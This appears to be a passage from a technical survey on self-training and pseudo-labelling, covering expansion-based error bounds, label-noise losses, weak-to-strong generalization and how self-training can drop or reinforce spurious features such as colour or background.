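The proof is a counting argument. Take 10,000 images, 1,000 of them with wrong pseudo-labels, and let $c = 6$. Assume for now that the student is perfectly consistent and that no neighbours belong to different classes. Suppose the student copies 300 of the 1,000 mistakes. By expansion, the neighbourhood of these 300 images contains at least 1,800 images of the same classes. At most 1,000 of them can have wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 800 have correct ones. A consistent student must give two neighbours the same answer, because both can be transformed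 into the same third image and its answer must stay the same under each transformation. It therefore also gets those 800 images wrong, disagreeing with their correct pseudo-labels.

Copying the 300 mistakes removes 300 disagreements with the pseudo-labels but adds at least 800 others. Counting the 700 mistakes it did not copy, this student disagrees with the pseudo-labels on at least 1,500 images. A classifier that labels every image correctly disagrees only on the 1,000 wrong pseudo-labels, so it fits the pseudo-labels better than the student does.

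The argument stops working when few mistakes remain. If the student copies $v$ mistakes, expansion guarantees at least $6v - 1{,}000$ correctly labelled neighbours, which exceeds $v$ only when $v$ is above 200. Below that, all the neighbours could have wrong pseudo-labels too. In general the limit is $\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}})/(c-1)$. The same amount of error can remain on images whose pseudo-labels were right, which gives 400 errors in total, or 4%. Adding the cost of imperfect separation, Wei and colleagues obtain for the best student $\hat G$

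$$\text{Err}(\hat G) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

If $c = 6$, the pseudo-labeller is wrong on 10% of images, and the separation failure is 0.5%, then the bound is $0.4 \times 10\% + 2.4 \times 0.5\% = 5.2\%$, about half the pseudo-labeller's error.

A shorter derivation of the same number uses Wei and colleagues' proof that the objective is never smaller than the classifier's true error. For the perfectly accurate classifier, the objective is $1.4 \times 0.10 + 2.4 \times 0.005 - 0.10 = 0.052$. The student minimises the objective, so its objective is at most 0.052, and so is its error. The pseudo-labeller agrees with its own labels everywhere, so the same inequality gives $0.10 \le 2.4\,R(G_{\text{pl}}) - 0.10$. Under expansion, a pseudo-labeller that is wrong on a tenth of the images must therefore have an inconsistency rate $R(G_{\text{pl}})$ of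 at least 8.3%.

The theorem requires that $\bar a$, the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the class where this share is highest, is below one third. Sets up to size $\bar a$ must also expand by a factor $\bar c$ of more than 3. The $c$ in the bound is the smaller of $\bar c$ and $1/\bar a$, so a value of 6 requires that no class has more than a sixth of its pseudo-labels wrong. At $c = 3$ the first factor in the bound is 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. Wei and colleagues also prove a version without pseudo-labels, in which consistency alone recovers the classes, though not their names, and relate it to pre-training methods such as BYOL.

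### Is expansion realistic?

Checking expansion requires access to the whole distribution. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, a network that can generate any number of realistic images, and grouped its output into ten broad classes such as dog, bird and truck. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images per class, and it misclassified 6.26% of new images. For 200 further images from each class, they searched the generator's output for a very similar image that the classifier got wrong. They found one for 20% of these images. The neighbourhood of the misclassified images was therefore about 3.2 times the size of the misclassified set (20% / 6.26%), or larger if the search missed some neighbours.

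A factor of 3.2 is only just above the theorem's minimum. The bound would be 5.7% plus the separation term, hardly better than the original 6.26%. In practice, self-training reduced the error to 4.31%. Wei and colleagues labelled 10,000 new images per class with the classifier and trained a student on them, adding virtual adversarial training (VAT), a consistency penalty that uses the small change to an image most likely to alter the prediction. Excluding neighbours almost identical to their starting image, the student was right on 67% of the misclassified neighbours from the search, and it corrected more of those that were closer to their starting images. This pattern is the best evidence that correctly labelled neighbours correct the mistakes. However, the 3.2 applies to a single set, all the mistakes of one classifier, whereas the definition of expansion covers every small set. Generated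 images may also be more smoothly connected than photographs.

The rows below show how much the consistency penalty adds in tests on existing datasets. In each row, a model trained on the first dataset pseudo-labelled the second, and the percentages are accuracies on the second. SVHN has photographed house numbers, and MNIST-M has handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Pseudo-labeller | Student, pseudo-labels only | Student, with VAT |
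|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

These are single runs, so the 0.3-point difference on CIFAR-10 means little. In the bottom three rows, the pseudo-labeller is wrong on more than a third of all images, so at least one class violates the theorem's condition, yet the student still improved. On MNIST-M, Wei and colleagues then dropped the pseudo-labels that the student fitted worst and minimised entropy on those images instead. This raised accuracy from 81.4% (with VAT and a further regulariser) to 93.8%. Minimising entropy without any pseudo-labels gave 28.9%, far below the accuracy of the model they had started from.

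### Isolated groups and badly learned classes

Two limits follow from the assumptions. They are readings of the theorem and not results that Wei and colleagues report.

Whether wrong pseudo-labels are corrected depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, or 5%, which is well below a third. Suppose the pseudo-labeller relies on the background and labels all 56 "landbird". As in Xie and colleagues' graph, no augmentation connects these images to the other waterbirds, so expansion fails. The objective then favours a student that repeats the 56 errors, since it agrees with every pseudo-label and can be perfectly consistent, over one that labels the images correctly and is penalised for 56 disagreements. If the same number of errors were scattered among all 1,113 waterbirds, they would have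 correctly labelled neighbours and could be corrected. Errors within the isolated group could also be corrected if the pseudo-labeller were right about most of its members and they were similar enough to one another.

The other limit concerns rare classes, because $\bar a$ is the error rate in the worst class, not the average. Suppose there are 9,900 images of a common class with 1% wrong pseudo-labels and 100 images of a rare class with 40% wrong. The overall error is only 1.4%, but $\bar a$ is 0.4, so the theorem doesn't apply. Self-training might still help the rare class, as it did on SVHN, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Even when the theorem applies, it bounds only the total error. If a rare class makes up 1% of the data, the model could get every example of it wrong and still meet a bound of 5.2%.

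### When the labels in the dataset are wrong

Neighbours can also correct mistakes that people made when they labelled the data. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, replaced each given label with a mixture of that label and the model's own current prediction. Let $t_k$ be 1 for the given class and 0 for the others, $q_k$ the model's probability for class $k$, and $z_k$ 1 for the model's most likely class and 0 for the others. Their "hard" bootstrapped loss is

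$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_k \bigl[\beta\, t_k + (1-\beta)\, z_k\bigr] \log q_k .$$

The "soft" version uses $q_k$ in place of $z_k$ and amounts to ordinary training plus entropy minimisation. Neither version changes the image. If most similar images have correct labels, the model should learn to predict the right class for a mislabelled image too, and its prediction can then offset the wrong label. Reed and colleagues warned that a model that gives its labels too little weight may become a "delusional agent".

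Suppose an annotator has labelled a 7 as a 1, and the model gives "7" a probability of 0.90 and "1" 0.05. With $\beta = 0.8$, the value that worked best on handwritten digits, the target is 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "7". The gradient that lowers the score for "7" has size $0.90 - 0.2 = 0.7$, compared with 0.9 in ordinary training. The wrong label has less influence, but training still pushes the model towards "1" on this image, and the network can still memorise the label if training goes on long enough. *L2B* (2022) points out that using a fixed $\beta$ for all examples doesn't prevent the model from fitting the wrong labels.

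Reed and colleagues' results varied with the type of problem in the labels. On faces labelled with one of seven emotions, where people often disagree about the label, the hard loss raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8% and the soft loss raised it to 85.6%. The largest gain was in detecting people in photographs. Annotators had missed many of the people, and ordinary training penalises the model for detecting anyone without a label. The hard loss raised average precision from 30.9% to 44.6%, but a simpler method that left the model's four most confident detections out of the loss achieved most of that gain, reaching 44.1%.

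Reed and colleagues' loss has no explicit consistency penalty. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*, first trained networks without such a penalty on CIFAR-100, with some labels deliberately changed, and measured how often a network gave an image and an augmented copy the same class. As the networks began to memorise the wrong labels, this share fell, much further for mislabelled images than for correctly labelled ones. This fits the theorem, under which a classifier that reproduces wrong labels must be inconsistent.

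They then added a consistency term. Their loss compares the given label $y$ with the average of the predictions $p_1$ and $p_2$ on two augmented copies, and also compares the two predictions with each other:

$$L_{\text{GJS}} = \text{JS}_\pi\!\left(y, \tfrac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right) + (1-\pi)\,\text{JS}_{1/2}(p_1, p_2).$$

Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\pi$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Unlike cross-entropy, the divergence has an upper limit, so one label that the model finds very unlikely can't produce an enormous loss. Englesson and Azizpour reimplemented the competing losses in one codebase and averaged five runs of each on CIFAR-100:

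| Loss | No changed labels | 60% changed at random | 40% changed, depending on class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.60% | 44.42% | 49.45% |
| Bootstrapped (Reed and colleagues) | 77.65% | 53.80% | 64.67% |
| JS, without consistency | 77.95% | 64.36% | 49.36% |
| GJS, with consistency | 79.27% | 70.15% | 63.70% |

With random changes, more than half of each class has a wrong label, well beyond the theorem's limit of a third. But 40% of the labels remain correct, and the wrong ones are spread over 99 other classes at about 0.6% each, so the correct label is still by far the most common in any group of similar images. The theorem's limit is much lower because it must hold for the least favourable arrangement of errors. Class-dependent changes are closer to the mistakes of a real classifier, and with them the bootstrapped loss did slightly better than the consistency loss.

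Englesson and Azizpour also tested whether the consistency term acts on the mislabelled images. With 40% of labels changed at random, accuracy was 71.5% without the term, 72.9% when it was applied only to correctly labelled images, 74.1% when it was applied only to mislabelled ones, and 74.7% when it was applied to both. The method also improved accuracy when the label errors occurred naturally, from 70.69% with cross-entropy to 77.99% on part of WebVision, a collection of web images with an estimated 20% wrong labels.

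### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the examples so far, teacher and student were usually about the same size. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made the pseudo-labeller much smaller than the student. They worked at OpenAI and intended the experiment as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small pre-trained language model on correct labels for half of a dataset, used it to label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger pre-trained model on those labels. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers,

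$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model after fine-tuning on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 50%.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. Across 22 language classification tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they recovered only about 10%. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to learn the teacher's errors.

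To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes as

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,\text{CE}(f(x), y_w) + \gamma\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x)).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, $y_w$ the teacher's label, $f(x)$ the student's prediction and $\hat f(x)$ the class that the student currently predicts. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that, with two classes, $\hat f(x)$ depends on whether the student's probability exceeds a threshold. The formula is Reed and colleagues' hard loss with $\beta = 1-\gamma$, except that $\gamma$ starts at zero and grows during training, so the student trains on the teacher's labels at first and increasingly on its own predictions later. Reed and colleagues had suggested a weight that changes over time as future work.

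With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced agreement between student and teacher, mainly on examples where the teacher was wrong. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The benefit was smaller in later experiments. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), models of the GPT-2 series improved only slightly. In *Generalizing Trust* (2025), which tested whether a weak model's trustworthiness carries over to a stronger one, performance tended to fall as the confidence loss was given more weight. A student has to have learned the task well in pre-training before its own predictions are worth reinforcing, which may explain why the largest gains came with GPT-4. Burns and colleagues balanced the two classes in every language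 task, so their results don't show what the loss does to a rare class.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, adapted the expansion argument to this setting. They relax two of its requirements. The student need only give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours, whereas Wei and colleagues count an example as inconsistent if a single neighbouring input changes the answer. And only sets that correspond to mistakes the student could actually make have to expand, which makes it possible in principle to check the assumption on a finite dataset. For one class, let $\varepsilon$ be the teacher's error, $d$ the student's disagreement with the teacher and $\rho$ the share of examples on which the student is not robust. Their bound on the student's error is

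$$d + \varepsilon\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\rho .$$

The factor $c$ here measures how far sets of correctly labelled examples reach, through their neighbours, into the wrongly labelled ones. A larger $c$ gives a stronger guarantee. Without expansion, the only general bound is $d + \varepsilon$.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a very crude teacher, which labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and gives no label otherwise. A student that only counts words could copy this rule exactly and learn nothing else. Their student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pre-trained network that represents the meaning of a text, and the neighbours of a review were its paraphrases. On the reviews that the teacher had labelled, a tighter version of the bound gave:

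| Reviews | Measured expansion | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

As the bound suggested, the student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, which had the worse pseudo-labels. The student also classified reviews containing neither word, with errors of 16% and 29%. These results come from a single dataset. The search for the worst-expanding set was heuristic, so the true expansion may be lower than measured.

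Newer theory covers students trained without a consistency penalty. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small convolutional network that learns from a linear one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but too much training can undo some of the gain, much as Burns and colleagues observed. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression with a teacher and student of the same kind, both trained to convergence. The student beats the teacher only if the number of pseudo-labels falls in an intermediate range, because with too few it learns too little and with too many it also learns the teacher's noise. More unlabelled data is therefore not always better when the student learns only from pseudo-labels.

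The kind of error matters as well. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared pairs of language models and found larger weak-to-strong gains on tasks where the two models' answers were less similar. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, derived a similar result for regression and extended it to data with a minority group, such as birds on the wrong background. Let the minority's share be $\eta_\ell$ in the teacher's labelled data, $\eta_u$ in the unlabelled data and $\eta_t$ in the test data. If teacher and student represent the groups in completely different ways and unlabelled data are plentiful, the errors are proportional to

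$$\text{teacher: } p + m(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + m(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 .$$

Here $p \ge 2$ reflects how complicated the teacher's representation of the groups is, and $m$ reflects how far apart the groups are. With $p = 2$, $m = 10$, and a minority share of 5% in the labelled data and 50% in the test data, the teacher's error is 4.0. The student's error is 1.0 if the minority makes up 5% of the unlabelled data, but 3.0 if it makes up 50%. This is probably because the student averages the teacher's predictions over the unlabelled data, and the teacher is most accurate on the mix of groups it trained on.

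Experiments with pre-trained image models on Waterbirds and three similar datasets showed the same pattern. When the teacher was trained on the original, biased data, students gained most from unlabelled data with the same bias, and gained less as the groups in that data became more balanced. Making the unlabelled data more balanced did help if the teacher was trained on balanced data. Collecting more photographs of waterbirds on land is therefore not enough if a biased teacher labels them.

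Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time on the pseudo-labelled examples where it is most confident, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a pseudo-label less than cross-entropy does. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data, and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 21% relative to the first round. The method needs no record of which images belong to the minority. With a biased teacher and balanced unlabelled data, the student did better on the minority even though the confident subset contained a smaller share of minority images and gave it fewer of them to train on, presumably because many of the discarded examples had wrong labels.

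## Coloured digits and hair colour: self-training that drops a spurious feature

Liu and colleagues found that students gained less from a biased teacher when the groups in the unlabelled data were more balanced. But in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved that self-training can reduce a model's weight on a spurious feature to zero if the unlabelled data is balanced so that the feature is independent of the label. The model must start out fairly accurate and relabel the data as it learns. The proof doesn't require augmentations or a consistency penalty.

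### A score made of signal and noise

Suppose a classifier has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). In the labelled source data, low digits tend to be red and high ones green. The unlabelled target data contain the same kinds of digits in random colours.

Chen and colleagues describe each input by two sets of numbers, $x_1$ for the signal (here, the digit's shape) and $x_2$ for the spurious feature (its colour). A linear classifier computes the score $w \cdot x = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$ and predicts class $+1$ or $-1$ from its sign. In the target data the two classes are equally common, and $x_2$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_2$, independent of both shape and class. The source classifier gives colour some weight because colour helped predict the class in the source data. The aim is to bring $w_2$ to zero without target labels. The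 results also hold if an unknown rotation has mixed the two sets, so shape and colour need not be separate coordinates.

It isn't obvious that self-training would stop using colour, because the pseudo-labels come from a classifier that relies partly on it. Unlike co-training, the algorithm isn't given groups of features that belong together, and colour can't predict the label in the target data.

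The loss on the target data is

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\exp(-|w\cdot x|)\bigr].$$

The loss is 1 for a score of 0 and 0.05 for a score of 3 or $-3$, so it is low for confident predictions of either class. Chen and colleagues use it instead of entropy because it is easier to analyse. Both functions peak around zero and flatten out as the score moves away from zero, and they had the same effect on two-class coloured digits. Doubling all the weights would lower the loss without changing any prediction, so the algorithm rescales $w$ to length 1 after every gradient step.

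Minimising this loss is a form of pseudo-labelling. If an example has score $s$ and pseudo-label $\hat y = \text{sign}(s)$, then $\exp(-\hat y s) = \exp(-|s|)$, and the gradients are also equal. Relabelling all the target data after every gradient step therefore produces the same sequence of classifiers as entropy minimisation with this loss.

The more usual procedure is to train the model for many steps before relabelling. On ten-class coloured digits, Chen and colleagues tried 3 rounds of labelling with 100 passes through the data per round, 6 rounds with 50 passes, and 30 rounds with 10. Target accuracy rose in every case, but entropy minimisation reached higher accuracy in the same computing time.

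### How noise changes the loss

Take one digit and let only its colour vary. Its shape contributes a fixed signal $m = w_1 \cdot x_1$ to the score, and its colour adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2 = w_2^\top \Sigma_2 w_2$. The less weight the classifier puts on colour, the smaller $\sigma$ is. Averaged over all colours, the loss for this digit is

$$g_\sigma(m) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\bigl[\exp(-|m+z|)\bigr].$$

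| Signal $m$ | Loss without noise | Loss with noise of standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

With a signal of 3, a colour that adds 1 to the score lowers the loss from 0.050 to 0.018, while a colour that subtracts 1 raises it to 0.135. The increase is larger than the decrease, so colour raises the average loss, and training can lower it by shrinking the weight on colour. With a signal of 0, a colour that shifts the score in either direction makes the prediction more confident. This lowers the loss, so training increases the weight on colour.

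Gradient descent takes small steps, so what counts is how the loss responds to a slight change in the noise. Chen and colleagues' expression for this slope simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial g_\sigma(m)}{\partial \sigma} = \sigma\, g_\sigma(m) - \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

At $\sigma = 1$, the slope is $+0.072$ for a signal of 3 and $-0.275$ for a signal of 0, and it changes sign at a signal of about 1.3. The slope also depends on how much the classifier already uses colour. For a signal of 1, it is $+0.096$ at $\sigma = 0.5$ but $-0.079$ at $\sigma = 1$, so the same digit reduces the weight on colour in a classifier that uses colour a little and increases it in one that uses colour a lot.

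More signal always lowers the loss, so the weight on shape grows at each step. Rescaling $w$ to length 1 then shrinks the weight on colour further.

This argument doesn't use the true label, so training removes the noise in the same way even if a digit of class $+1$ has a signal of $-3$. The classifier then gets that digit wrong in every colour. Self-training can help overall only if the signal already has the same sign as the true label for most examples.

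### When the weight on colour grows

Chen and colleagues give two examples in which self-training makes the classifier rely more on the spurious feature. In the simpler one, the source classifier ignores shape, so every signal is 0 and training on any digit pushes towards more noise. This classifier is right only half the time on the target data, so requiring a decent starting accuracy rules out this case.

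The other example shows that a low starting loss is not enough. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 digits have signals of $15$ or $-15$ and the last one has a signal of 0, with $\sigma = 1$. The average loss is only 0.0005. But the digits with strong signals have almost no loss whatever their colour, so their slopes are about 0.0000005 each, or 0.0005 for all 999 together. The digit with a signal of 0 has a slope of $-0.275$, which outweighs all the others combined, so the weight on colour grows.

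If most digits had moderate signals such as 3, their slopes would easily outweigh the slope of the undecided one. The theory therefore needs target data with a continuous range of confidence, rather than a large group of near-certain examples and a small, isolated group of undecided ones.

### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues first treat the case where the signal is a single number with a Gaussian distribution, centred on $\gamma$ for one class and $-\gamma$ for the other. If the source classifier's error on the target data is at most $\rho$, a limit that depends on the variances, self-training converges to the most accurate classifier possible, which puts no weight on the spurious feature. The weight falls below any chosen $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. To achieve this with probability $1-\delta$, the algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\delta)$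 unlabelled examples.

When every variance is 1 and $w$ has length 1, the limit $\rho$ on the starting error is about 0.6%, so the theorem covers only source classifiers that are at least 99.4% accurate on the target data. In a simulation, self-training succeeded from a worse start. The data had two signal coordinates and two spurious ones, and the source classifier was 95.9% accurate, with a weight of 0.33 on each spurious coordinate. Entropy minimisation reduced both weights to 0 and raised accuracy to 97.5%, the best possible on these data. Pseudo-labelling in 200 rounds, ignoring examples with scores between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, gave nearly the same result.

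The more general theorem allows a signal with many coordinates, distributed as a mixture of several clusters. It makes these assumptions:

- Seen along any direction, each cluster has a single peak and thin tails (log-concavity), and its density doesn't change too abruptly (log-smoothness). This excludes the example with one isolated undecided digit.
- The clusters are far enough apart that some classifier with no weight on the spurious feature has a very low loss.
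- The source classifier also has a very low loss, and its weights on the signal have a length of at least 1/2.
- The spurious feature adds little noise to the source classifier's score. The bound on $\sigma^2$ depends on the shape of the clusters, and is at most about 0.03.

Under these assumptions, the weight on the spurious feature again falls below $\varepsilon$ in about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. The theorem does not guarantee the accuracy of the final classifier, because self-training may converge to one that uses the signal poorly.

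Chen and colleagues describe the required source classifier as "decently accurate", but the constants in their proof make the requirement much stricter. For Gaussian clusters with variance 1, the loss must be below roughly $10^{-12}$, which puts the cluster centres more than 25 standard deviations from the class boundary. No realistic dataset meets this condition. The proof shows that the mechanism works under some conditions, but only experiments can show how accurate the source classifier must be in practice.

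### Coloured digits

Chen and colleagues built their digit datasets from MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied each image into two colour channels, one with brightness $v$ and the other with brightness $1-v$. In the ten-class source data, an image of digit $k$ had a random $v$ between $k/10$ and $(k+1)/10$ with probability 0.95, and otherwise one between 0 and 1. In the target data, $v$ was always a random number between 0 and 1. They trained a small three-layer network on 20,000 labelled source images and then minimised entropy on 30,000 unlabelled target images.

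| Dataset | Target accuracy before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 81% | 88% |
| Ten-class digits, correlation 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| Two-class digits | 94% | 96% |
| Ten-class digits, correlation 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

Raising the probability from 0.95 to 0.97 reversed the effect of self-training on the ten-class digits. Among 20,000 source images, the number whose colour fell in another digit's range dropped only from about 900 to about 540. With fewer exceptions to learn from, the network relied more on colour and reached only 72% accuracy on the target data before self-training, which then reinforced its mistakes. The minimum starting accuracy for self-training to help on this task is presumably between 72% and 82%. Accuracy on held-out source images was still 98%, so it would not have revealed the problem.

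Chen and colleagues checked the mechanism more closely in the two-class version. For each of 10,000 test images, they drew 1,000 random colours and recorded the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. The mean of this difference over the colours corresponds to the signal, and its standard deviation to the noise. They counted an image as explained by the theory if self-training kept the sign of the mean, moved the mean further from zero and reduced the standard deviation. This was true of 9,251 images, or 93%.

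These made-up numbers illustrate how self-training corrects a mistake under this account. Before self-training, the mean for an image is 1 and its actual colour contributes $-1.5$, so the score is $-0.5$ and the prediction is wrong. Afterwards, the mean is 2 and the colour contributes $-0.5$, so the score is 1.5 and the prediction is right. Self-training also creates mistakes. An image with a mean of $-1$ may be classified correctly only because its colour adds 1.5, and it is misclassified once colour has less influence.

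Self-training corrected the predictions for 349 images and made 86 correct predictions wrong. The theory accounts for 271 of the corrections (78%) and 45 of the new mistakes (52%). The overall figure of 93% comes mostly from images whose predictions didn't change, so it overstates how well the theory explains the gain in accuracy. Still, the results are considerable support for a theory of linear classifiers, given that the network has several layers and colour is not a separate input.

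### Hair colour

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes including gender and hair colour. Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict gender from 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who were not blond, so hair colour alone was enough to determine gender in the source data. The target data were 57,000 unlabelled photographs with the dataset's natural mix of hair colours.

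The source classifier was 94% accurate on source photographs and 81% on target photographs, and its target accuracy rose to 88% after self-training. Chen and colleagues kept the loss on the labelled photographs alongside the entropy loss during self-training, so that the classifier wouldn't drift too far from its starting point. The network could not have learned to ignore hair colour from the labelled photographs, because relying on hair colour never caused errors on them. In a random sample of the predictions that self-training corrected, most of the people were blond women, men who were not blond, or people with hats or unusual hairstyles.

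The target photographs don't quite match the theory, which requires hair colour to be independent of gender. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so the natural correlation is the opposite of the one in the source data. Self-training still helped, which suggests that exact independence isn't necessary when the unlabelled data contradict the source correlation.

### If the correlation persists in the unlabelled data

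The outcome is different if the target data contain the same correlation as the source data. Chen and colleagues don't analyse this case, but their loss makes it easy to see what would happen. Suppose every example has a signal of 3 in the direction of its true class, and the spurious feature adds $a$ to the score's size with probability $p$ and subtracts $a$ otherwise. For $a$ below 3, the average loss is

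$$e^{-3}\bigl(p\,e^{-a} + (1-p)\,e^{a}\bigr),$$

which is smallest at $a = \tfrac12 \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Leaving aside the rescaling of $w$, the best contribution for the spurious feature is 0 when $p = 0.5$. It is 0.20 when $p = 0.6$ and 1.47 when $p = 0.95$. A weaker correlation leads the classifier to use the feature less, but only a broken one leads it to drop the feature altogether.

Chen and colleagues advise collecting large and diverse unlabelled datasets. Under their theory, the data must be diverse in a particular way, with many examples in which the spurious feature and the true class disagree. These examples don't need labels, but whoever collects the data must either suspect the feature or collect broadly enough to include such examples by chance.

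This result and Liu and colleagues' finding about balanced unlabelled data come from different training procedures, so they need not conflict. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the teacher labels the data once and the student fits those labels by least squares, so any bias in the labels remains. In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, the labels change at every step and the loss favours confident predictions, which removes the noise from colour.

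### Theory beyond Gaussian features and linear models

Later theory has relaxed some of these assumptions, though usually without modelling a spurious feature. In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) still study linear classifiers but replace Gaussian classes with a broader family of rotationally symmetric distributions. They prove that if any pseudo-labeller starts with an error below a fixed rate, repeated self-training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible error, using on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled examples in $d$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. A number of labelled examples proportional to $d$ is enough to train such a pseudo-labeller. Rotational symmetry means that each class varies equally in all directions, which excludes a spurious feature that varies much more than the signal.

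*How does unlabeled data improve generalization in self-training?* (2022) gives a theory for networks with one hidden layer. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (2021) proves that a modified form of self-training works under the expansion assumption, and constructs cases where standard self-training fails.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses pseudo-labels to relearn an unstable feature instead of dropping it. One classifier, which uses only stable features, labels the new data. A second classifier learns from these labels how the unstable feature relates to the classes in that data. If most waterbirds in a new region live in forests, the second classifier can learn to treat forest as a sign of a waterbird. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, but the method estimates how many from the first classifier's own probabilities, so it can correct for the errors without true labels.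 This correction is possible as long as the stable features carry some information about the class. Unlike Chen and colleagues' algorithm, the method needs a way to tell stable features from unstable ones.

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses how many times a model should relabel its data, using linear regression with more parameters than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later one learns from its predecessor's predictions on fresh inputs. Each round removes some of the noise that the first model fitted, but also some of the signal. In a direction where the inputs have variance $s$, each fit keeps a fraction $s/(s+\tau)$ of the signal, where $\tau$ is the ratio of parameters to examples minus 1.

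In one case, there are twice as many parameters as examples ($\tau = 1$), the signal has strength 1 along a direction with variance 25, all other directions have variance 1, and the label noise has variance 4. Their formulas give an error of 4.07 for the first model and 1.09 after three rounds of self-training. The error then rises to 1.28 after five rounds and about 3.1 after ten, and eventually approaches 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

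Wu and colleagues don't include a spurious feature, but they find that repeated training preserves whatever varies most in the inputs, whether or not it is related to the true label. If this carried over to photographs, a model could retain a strongly varying background and lose the finer details that distinguish one bird from another. Their regression lacks the mechanism that removed colour from the digit classifier, which was a loss that favours confident predictions.

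### Tests in which entropy minimisation made things worse

Later experiments on similar datasets were less favourable. Many of them concern test-time adaptation, in which a trained model updates itself on unlabelled test data as they arrive, often one batch at a time. Tent is a method that does this by minimising entropy. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested it on another two-class version of coloured digits and on Waterbirds:

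| Model | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 63.4% | 20.1% | 83.2% | 64.9% |
| Tent | 57.1% | 9.8% | 83.0% | 54.1% |
| DeYO | 78.2% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 73.9% |

The digits result fits Chen and colleagues' theory, since a starting accuracy of 63% is low for a two-class task. The Waterbirds result is more troubling because the classifier started at 83%, about the same as the ten-class digit classifier that self-training improved. Average accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on the worst group fell by almost 11 points. A decent average accuracy at the start is therefore not enough for self-training to work if the classifier relies on the background for one group.

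Within that group, the quarter of the images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. In heat maps of a few confident predictions, the network focused mainly on the bird when it was right and more on the background when it was wrong. The theory assumes that the spurious feature adds only a little noise to the score, but here it produced some of the most confident scores, so selecting examples by confidence would favour those examples.

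*Entropy is not Enough* also treats an example as harmful to a linear model if updating on it reduces the gap between the average scores of the two classes. The update adds a multiple of the example's features to the weights, with the sign of its pseudo-label. A landbird over water with a confident "waterbird" pseudo-label can be harmful because the update increases how much the landbird's own features contribute to the "waterbird" score.

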